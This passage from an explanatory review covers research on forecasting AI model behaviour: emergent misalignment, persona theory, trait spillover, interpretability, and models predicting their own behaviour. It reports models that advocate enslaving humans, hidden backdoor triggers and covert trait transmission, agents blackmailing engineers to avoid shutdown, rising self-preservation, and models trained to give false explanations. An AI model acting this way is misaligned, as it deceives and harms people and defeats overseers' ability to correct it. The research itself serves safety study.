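The full version also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. Its 57 settings are the same for every agent, and Brown and Young chose them to fit the real agents' choices. In the hardest test, they chose the settings using only agents with one stage of training, then predicted the choices of agents with two. In the other test, they used agents trained without a worthless second object to predict the choices of agents trained with one. The table shows the average error, where zero is a perfect forecast.

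| Forecast | Two stages of training | Worthless second object |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of training | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last training goal | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.378 | 0.366 |

For types of training it had not been fitted to, the method's error was about half that of a random guess. The order of training changed the error only slightly, although it strongly affected some agents. On the full set of agents, the predictor's error was 0.151. When Brown and Young instead fitted a value for every colour and shape directly to each agent's observed choices, the error was still 0.125. Giving every object its own value lowered it only to 0.092. Most of the predictor's error would therefore remain even with the best possible values, because one fixed value per object does not fully describe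 how the agents choose.

Doing the same for a chatbot would be much harder. Brown and Young could list every feature that distinguished the objects because they had designed them, but nobody has such a list for two years of refund emails. Their agents also all used the same type of network in the same kind of maze, and they trained only one agent for each training history.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

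The features that language models learn in training can be much less obvious than colour and shape. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature in January 2026, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice.

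Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. On eight questions, the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The highest rate across all the models was 50%. The team had selected the questions, so these figures don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

The comparison experiments suggest that the models learned more than a habit of writing bad code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational code still contained security flaws, but the user had a legitimate reason for wanting them. Betley's team also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so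 a safety test without the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

Before publishing these results, the team asked other researchers in the field, who rated them as very surprising when shown a range of possible outcomes. Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues reported another surprising result in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). After they fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states.

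### The persona account

The best-known attempt to explain such results is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic. They start from the fact that a language model first learns to continue all sorts of text, including stories, speeches and arguments on web forums. To do this well, it has to represent many kinds of people and fictional characters. Further training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant that users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character in other situations too.

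In a strict version of the account, fine-tuning works like updating on evidence:

$$P(\text{character}\mid\text{request, reply})\ \propto\ P(\text{character})\times P(\text{reply}\mid\text{request, character})$$

Suppose there are only three possible characters, and that a competent and ethical one would put a security flaw in 2% of programs, a malicious one in 80% and a careless one in 50%. The weights change quickly:

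| | Competent and ethical | Malicious | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| After one flawed program | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| After two flawed programs | 4% | 69% | 27% |

If the user asks for flawed code, all three characters might supply it equally often, and the weights would not change. This explains why a legitimate reason for the request prevents the wider misbehaviour. Developers now use this effect deliberately in a technique called inoculation prompting, adding an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples so that the model does not learn to misbehave in general. The outdated bird names fit as well, because a person who uses them probably lives in the 19th century.

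Taken literally, the formula would give the malicious character almost all the weight after 6,000 flawed programs, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave ordinary answers to most of the selected questions. This evidence is not decisive, because a malicious character might often hide its intentions, but Marks and colleagues also think the strict version is probably too strong.

A bigger problem for a forecaster is that nobody can look up the characters' starting weights. If the careless character's had been much higher than the malicious one's, the same formula would have predicted sloppy work instead of hostility. Marks and colleagues say that others had discussed the main idea since at least 2022, yet emergent misalignment still came as a surprise in 2025. So far, the account has explained results better than it has predicted them.

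Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete the account is. The network might only simulate the assistant, as a computer runs a program, or it might have aims of its own that could override the assistant's. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to report a coin toss. Heads meant Claude would get a harmless task, and tails a harmful one. Claude completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its assistant training, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances across 50 variations. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the assistant was not supposed to write. Marks and colleagues think much longer reinforcement learning could make the account less accurate, although they did not notice this in 2025.

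### Measuring spillover

Spillover is a change in one propensity caused by training or prompting for a different one. To find out how well anyone can predict it, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured it for 24 traits, including cooperation, honesty, flattery, power-seeking and self-preservation. Warncke, who had helped to discover emergent misalignment, supervised the project. The team worked with Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model (from before its training as an assistant), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They tried to strengthen each trait in four ways:

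- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions to show the trait
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 examples of replies that show the trait
- reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for replies that show more of the trait

System prompts do not work on a base model, and the team did not use examples in the prompt with Nemotron, so there were 240 runs. The team excluded 24 runs that hardly changed the trait they were meant to strengthen.

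Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the replies to at least 100 test questions per trait, from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues converted each score *s* as follows:

$$\ell=\log\frac{s+0.5}{100.5-s}$$

The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 96 counts about as much as one from 50 to 71. To measure the spillover from trait A to trait B, the team strengthened A, then divided the change in B's average converted score by the typical spread of those scores. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the trait the team was trying to strengthen.

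Hunter and colleagues then compared several ways to predict the spillover from fine-tuning. The table shows how well each forecast ranked the effects.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with observed spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning for other traits ("drift") | 0.58 |
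| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning for no trait in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

If the forecasts and the effects both followed bell curves, forecasts with a correlation of 0.71 would put two randomly chosen effects in the right order about 76% of the time. Forecasts with a correlation of 0.35 would do so about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

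The forecasts at the top of the table came from experiments, and those based on reasoning did much worse. Claude Opus 5.5 could read the test questions and scoring instructions but not the results. Hunter and colleagues asked it to make predictions under ten sets of instructions, eight of which gave it a theory to use, including the persona account. None of the theories clearly improved on its own judgement. Models predicting their own spillover did worse still, although other methods of self-prediction may work better.

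Before the shop fine-tunes its model to sell more extended warranties, it could use the best method in the table by fine-tuning two cheaper models on the same examples and checking whether they become less honest about refunds. Testing the existing model with a system prompt that tells it to push warranties would be quicker and cheaper, but probably less accurate.

### Drift and the training examples

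Drift predicted the spillover as well as a system prompt did, even though it does not depend on which trait the fine-tuning was for. For example, it predicts the effect of cooperation training on honesty from the average effect on honesty of training for all the other traits. Much of the spillover therefore seems to come from fine-tuning itself. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning generally made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, show less concern for the user and claim more often to be sentient. These changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between the model and its base version, as if fine-tuning for almost anything partly undid the model's training as an assistant.

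This may help to explain the study's most worrying results. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on the team's scale, averaged over the three models. But average drift raised such compliance by 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B, so much of the effect may have had little to do with cooperation. Fine-tuning models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Both increases appeared in all three models, but Hunter and colleagues were reporting the largest of many effects, and effects selected this way tend to be smaller when the experiment is repeated.

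Spillover can also depend on which model wrote the training examples. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary replies written by three other models. Its traits moved clearly towards the writer's for two of the three, but for the third the link was no better than chance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* concerns visibly bad examples, but harmful examples can also look harmless to a forecaster who reads them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had the misaligned model write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, yet training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

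The three models in the spillover study trained on the same examples, and replies that show one trait usually contain hints of others. Hunter and colleagues could not tell how much of the agreement between models came from these shared hints and how much from the way models learn. A shop that tested cheaper models on its own emails would not need to separate these two causes, but the 0.71 figure might not apply if the shop changed the emails after testing.

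The team ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. If a second run would have produced different spillover, part of the forecasting error is due to chance, and no forecasting method could remove it. They also used one judge model for all the scores. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, largely agreed with it on 1,200 replies, with a correlation of 0.92, but people checked only a few of the replies. The results may also differ for larger models or ones trained in other ways.

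### How well the personas fit

According to the persona account, traits that tend to occur together in people should also change together in models. Hunter and colleagues found some support for this. Changes in 19 of the traits fell into three groups, which were much the same in all three models and accounted for about half the variation. For example, power-seeking was grouped with narcissism and flattery, while caring about users was grouped with agreeableness and changed in the opposite direction to punitiveness. Correlations from human psychology predicted spillover better than chance, and reached 0.41 for the pairs of traits most strongly linked in people.

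But cooperation was a clear exception. Fine-tuning for it made models less agreeable, less caring towards users and more punitive, whereas human psychology predicts the opposite. Even if a cooperative character goes along with any request, including a harmful one, that doesn't explain why it would care less about the user. Spite was another exception. Fine-tuning for spite increased power-seeking, but fine-tuning for power-seeking or narcissism hardly affected spite.

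Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait also had noticeably different side effects, and Hunter and colleagues say the persona account does not explain this difference. Supporters of the account could reply that the two methods reward different texts and so give different evidence about the assistant's character. But a forecaster would then need to know what character the model infers from each set of texts, and asking what a person would infer is evidently not enough. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the account is broadly right about the direction of the changes but far from complete.

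### Good behaviour that carries over

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, an AI agent could reach its goal or avoid being shut down by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer about an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

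The team first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When they used replies in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

They got the same improvement with a much smaller set of examples that looked nothing like the tests. In these examples, the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, and it had no tools and no goal of its own to protect. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment on separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests. The model then hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more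 often than later models in situations unlike its training. A forecaster who relied on its blackmail score would have been too optimistic.

In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and stories about AI systems that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though few if any of the stories involved anything like blackmail. The persona account would predict this, because both the documents and the stories describe the character the assistant should have. The account also fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

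But the effect depended on details that a forecaster could easily overlook. When writing the advice examples, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude revise each reply to match the constitution more closely. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the tests instead of about 1%. Someone who knew only that the examples contained ethical advice could not have predicted which result would occur.

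Earlier training matters too, as it did in the mazes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. Anyone predicting the effect of the shop's fine-tuning might therefore need to know how the supplier trained the model, which suppliers rarely disclose in full.

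Even full knowledge of a model's training might not be enough to predict how it will behave in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found their best examples by trying many versions of the training data and testing the resulting models. They warn that showing a model good behaviour is often not enough, and say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work better than others. A developer with a new set of examples would therefore still have to test a model trained on them.

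## Predicting behaviour from a model's internals or its own reports

Tests of a newly trained model cover only the cases that somebody tries. A forecaster with access to the model's parameters can also study how it computes its answers, which is the aim of interpretability research. Anyone can ask the model what it would do.

### Two networks that add

Suppose we train two networks on all 441 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 20. One learns the rule for addition, while the other stores the 441 answers and, for any other sum, gives the stored answer to the closest sum in its training data.

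| Sum | In training | Network with the rule | Network with stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 15 | Yes | 27 | 27 |
| 12 + 30 | No | 42 | 32 |
| 60 + 70 | No | 130 | 40 |

Both networks score 100% on the training sums, so that score cannot distinguish them. Someone who knew how each one worked could fill in the last two rows, including the second network's mistakes, without running either. Testing both networks on one large sum would also reveal the difference, so knowing the mechanism is most useful when nobody can test the new cases or knows which ones to test.

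Researchers have worked out the rule that some small networks use for addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Earlier studies left one part of these networks unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how that part contributes to the calculation and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

### Which rule a network has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could classify the training strings correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

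| String | Kind seen in training | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `(()` | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `)(` | No | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| `())(` | No | Accept | Reject | Accept |

All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar kinds of string. On new kinds, most followed the counting or nesting rule to varying degrees, but a few classified strings by the first bracket alone. Those few cannot have used the first-bracket rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted unbalanced strings such as `(()`. A forecaster who relied on their past behaviour would have ruled it out. Li and colleagues suspect this rule was left over from an early stage of training.

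To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers examined its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. In some networks, the amount of attention a head gave to a position clearly differed depending on whether more brackets had closed than opened by that point. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. The researchers found a similar link in 79 small language models that had learned to turn English statements into questions.

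The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with the most common type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule more closely. An attention pattern can therefore be a useful sign of a rule without helping the network apply it. But the researchers could establish the link between the heads and the rule only because they had hundreds of similar networks to compare, whereas a company may train its largest model only once.

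### Prediction as a test of explanations

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) argues that researchers should judge explanations of a model partly by whether they predict its behaviour on unseen data. Explanations should also be falsifiable and reproducible.

They give the example of a model that translates into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word might represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data fits both. If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing the gender by profession, which may be an unwanted bias. The two explanations make different predictions about a male nurse, so testing the model on a sentence about one would help decide between them.

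Lee and colleagues report no new experiments, but they cite several in which explanations failed on new data. In one, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature (a pattern of internal activity linked to a concept) that seemed to represent refusal, but it did not work when the model processed ordinary web text. The paper rates four families of interpretability methods on three criteria, and none gets a clear yes for prediction. Attention-based methods fail all three, which seems too harsh given how well attention patterns predicted the behaviour of the bracket networks.

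### Checking that a known mechanism is still at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, applied the same idea to Llama-3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. One of their tasks was to say whether a price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found where the model represents the results of the two comparisons this requires. To judge whether the model's answer to a new question is likely to be right, Huang and colleagues proceed as follows:

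1. Run the model on the new question and record the part of its activations that represents the comparisons. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.
2. Copy that part into runs on familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often these runs now produce the same answer as the new question did. The more often they do, the more likely that answer is to be right.

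When the team changed the currency format, this method had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence and 0.5 for guessing. The team tested ten changes across five tasks, and the method performed best on eight of the changes.

The method was less useful for general-knowledge questions, where researchers know only part of the mechanism. After the team added distracting text, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for confidence, but confidence did slightly better on the unaltered questions. None of the changes altered the task itself. The shop could use such a method only if somebody first found out how the model diagnoses a burner.

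### Proofs built from an explanation

Knowing how a network works can also make it easier to prove how well it performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers use a network's parameters, a precise definition of the task and its inputs, and an explanation of the mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs.

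The head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the number with the most weight to the output. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The head therefore gives 50 about 480 times as much weight as 45, but only 3.4 times as much as 49, so close numbers are harder to separate.

The network has 64<sup>4</sup> (about 17 million) possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on all of them. A shorter one uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and makes pessimistic assumptions about the rest. An even shorter proof uses more of the explanation.

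| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2<sup>47</sup>, about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup>, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2<sup>21</sup>, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves out small contributions to the output that look like noise. These may nearly cancel in practice, but a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of structureless errors. It gets worse as the number of components grows, which is a serious obstacle to proving similar guarantees for a large language model.

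A better explanation of a network can improve the guarantee. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied small networks that combine mathematical operations, such as two reorderings of five objects. Its explanation led to shorter proofs and higher guaranteed accuracy than earlier explanations did. Such proofs cover every permitted input, whereas most neural-network verification covers a small region around one input. But a proof for inputs of four numbers up to 63 does not apply to inputs with five numbers or with numbers above 63.

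### Estimating the odds of a rare output

A guarantee of 95% accuracy allows any behaviour in the other 5% of cases. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies ways to estimate the probability of an output so rare that an ordinary sample would almost never contain it. These methods need the model and an exact description of how its inputs are generated.

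They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random strings of Spanish words. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token, using only about 65,000 runs. The true probabilities, measured with about 4 billion runs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

Wu and Hilton applied one approach, importance sampling, to the inputs, searching for ones that made the rare token more likely. Angell and colleagues later applied importance sampling to a model's replies. Wu and Hilton's other approach does not need to find any input that produces the token. Its best version records the model's final activations in each run, splits each set into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 runs give more than 4 billion combinations.

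Suppose a rare output requires unusually high values in both parts, and each part is high in 1 of every 10,000 runs. A sample of 65,000 runs would contain six or seven high values of each part but, if the parts are independent, probably no run in which both are high. The output's probability is 1 in 100 million if the parts are independent but 1 in 10,000 if they always rise together, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

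Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that do not search for examples. If a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that produced a given output, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, worked with the same sort of small transformer. Like Eshra and colleagues' method, theirs moves towards the rare output in stages, but it adjusts the model's activations instead of its prompts. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted equally, it beat the recombining method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. If underestimates are much worse, as they might be for a developer looking for catastrophic failures, the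 recombining method can be the better choice because it tends to overestimate.

Neither of these studies worked from the parameters alone. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did, for a simpler kind of network, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They started with the average and spread of the inputs, then calculated how each layer changes these and other summary figures, without running any samples through the network. At some computing budgets, their estimates of a network's average output were over 100 times better than those from sampling, and for rare events the advantage grew with rarity. However, the networks were untrained, with random parameters and at most 256 units per layer. Training may create patterns that a few summary figures miss.

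All these methods also require an exact description of the inputs, and nobody can write one for next year's emails about cookers. Wu and Hilton suggest using a very broad distribution of inputs, in which anything the model might later receive has at least a small probability. This might reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But the result, like the estimates of Eshra and colleagues, would not be a rate for real use.

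### Reading what a model was fine-tuned on

Activations can also contain traces of a model's training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated text through models before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the old activations from the new ones at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences. They converted these averages into related words, and also added an amplified version to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote.

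One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its differences gave words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team amplified these differences and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

The team gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested the agent on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, and others hid a secret word in a guessing game.

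| What the agent could use | Broad purpose identified | Most details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues warn that these models were unusually easy to interpret. Every training example concerned the same narrow subject, and the models seem to have learned to represent that subject all the time. The kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the narrow training data weakened the traces so much that the agents usually failed. Success on narrowly trained models is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a commercial chatbot.

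Even with a correct reading, a forecaster learns only what the model was trained on, and must still predict how that training will affect its behaviour. For example, someone who learned that a model was fine-tuned on insecure code would still have had to predict that it would say AI should enslave humans.

### A formula for tipping points

In October 2026 the physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo published a formula meant to predict when a chatbot will switch from desirable to undesirable answers. According to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, the formula tracks the residual vector, a list of numbers that each layer of a model updates as it processes a prompt. Johnson compares this vector to a compass needle that can swing towards good or bad outputs.

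The order of a user's questions can be enough to change whether a model's answers are acceptable. Johnson and Huo asked GPT-2 about vaccines, hurting others and self-harm. When "Are vaccines bad?" came first, the answers were acceptable, but when it came last, the answers that followed were concerning. Johnson says tests on open models show that the formula works as an early warning.

The tests used GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which are old models without the safety training of current assistants. Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objects that the formula reduces a huge system to one tiny component, like explaining a car by studying a single spark plug. Xing also says that the simplified model cannot represent safety training and that the results are not significant evidence for the conclusions. Johnson replies that the tested models have the same basic design as the most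 advanced systems, and that some have billions of parameters.

The shared design gives little reason to expect the formula to work on a current assistant, since even bracket networks with the same design could learn different rules. Safety training is also meant to change how a model answers such questions. Showing that the formula works would require running it on a current assistant and counting both missed warnings and false alarms, as Howe did for the early signs of copying.

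### Asking the model

The manager could ask the shop's model whether it would report a gas leak that delayed a job, then put it in that situation and compare its answer with what it does. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the standard test of such self-prediction in *Looking Inward*, using much simpler questions. For example, they asked a model whether the next number it gave in the sequence "1, 4, 6" would be odd or even. In a separate conversation, they asked it to continue the sequence and checked whether its prediction was right. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning first.

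At first, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The team then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of that behaviour and tested them on other sets of questions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement alone doesn't show that a model has special knowledge of itself, since any model might learn to predict another from enough examples. So the team also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 3.1 70B, using the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour as Llama had received. Llama's predictions of itself were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning, and its predictions changed to match.

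Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report a property of it. This would be harder for long answers, and models indeed could not predict properties of a story they would write. Learning to predict themselves also did not make models better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. In later work on a harder problem, Hunter and colleagues found that models' forecasts of how training would change their own traits were among the least accurate of those tested.

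### Explanations that may be false

A model can also explain a decision it has already made, and a forecaster can use that explanation to predict the model's other decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a model with 2 billion parameters to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite the wrong facts with confidence. A forecaster built from two other language models saw ten decisions and predicted 90 more.

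| What the forecaster saw | True explanations | No explanations learned | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| The decisions and the best internal tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

True explanations improved the forecasts more than any internal tool did, while false ones made them slightly worse. The best tool estimated how much each fact contributed to a decision, and it helped whether or not the model gave true explanations. Most of the other tools did not reliably improve the forecasts. For models that had learned no explanations and whose rules used four facts, every method was about 57% to 61% accurate, not much better than guessing.

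A forecaster who doesn't know whether an explanation is true can check it against further decisions. Zhong and colleagues tested this only on new cases of the same kind of decision, so an explanation that passes could still be wrong in a different domain.

### When the signal meets a new domain

An internal signal, like a test score, can stop predicting behaviour in a new domain. In the bracket networks, a quarter of the most common nesting-related heads switched to favouring the opposite positions on new strings. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed it greatly on new ones. An experiment on familiar data could therefore suggest that a component hardly matters even if the network depends on it for other data.

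Some internal signals do carry over to new kinds of input. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, used only text to find the model's features, but they also responded to images. One feature responded both to discussions of security flaws and to code containing them. The researchers call these observations very preliminary, and say that interpretability can support confidence in a model's safety only if the analysis holds outside the data used to develop it.

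*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, proposes checking this by changing the data so that the supposed mechanism would still work but any competing shortcut would fail, and predicting the result in advance. If the shop had found an internal signal that its model was about to give a wrong answer about a refund, it could test the signal on questions about cookers, using some for which a gas engineer had confirmed the right advice. Checking an existing signal might take fewer of these questions than fitting a new one, but refund emails alone would not be enough.
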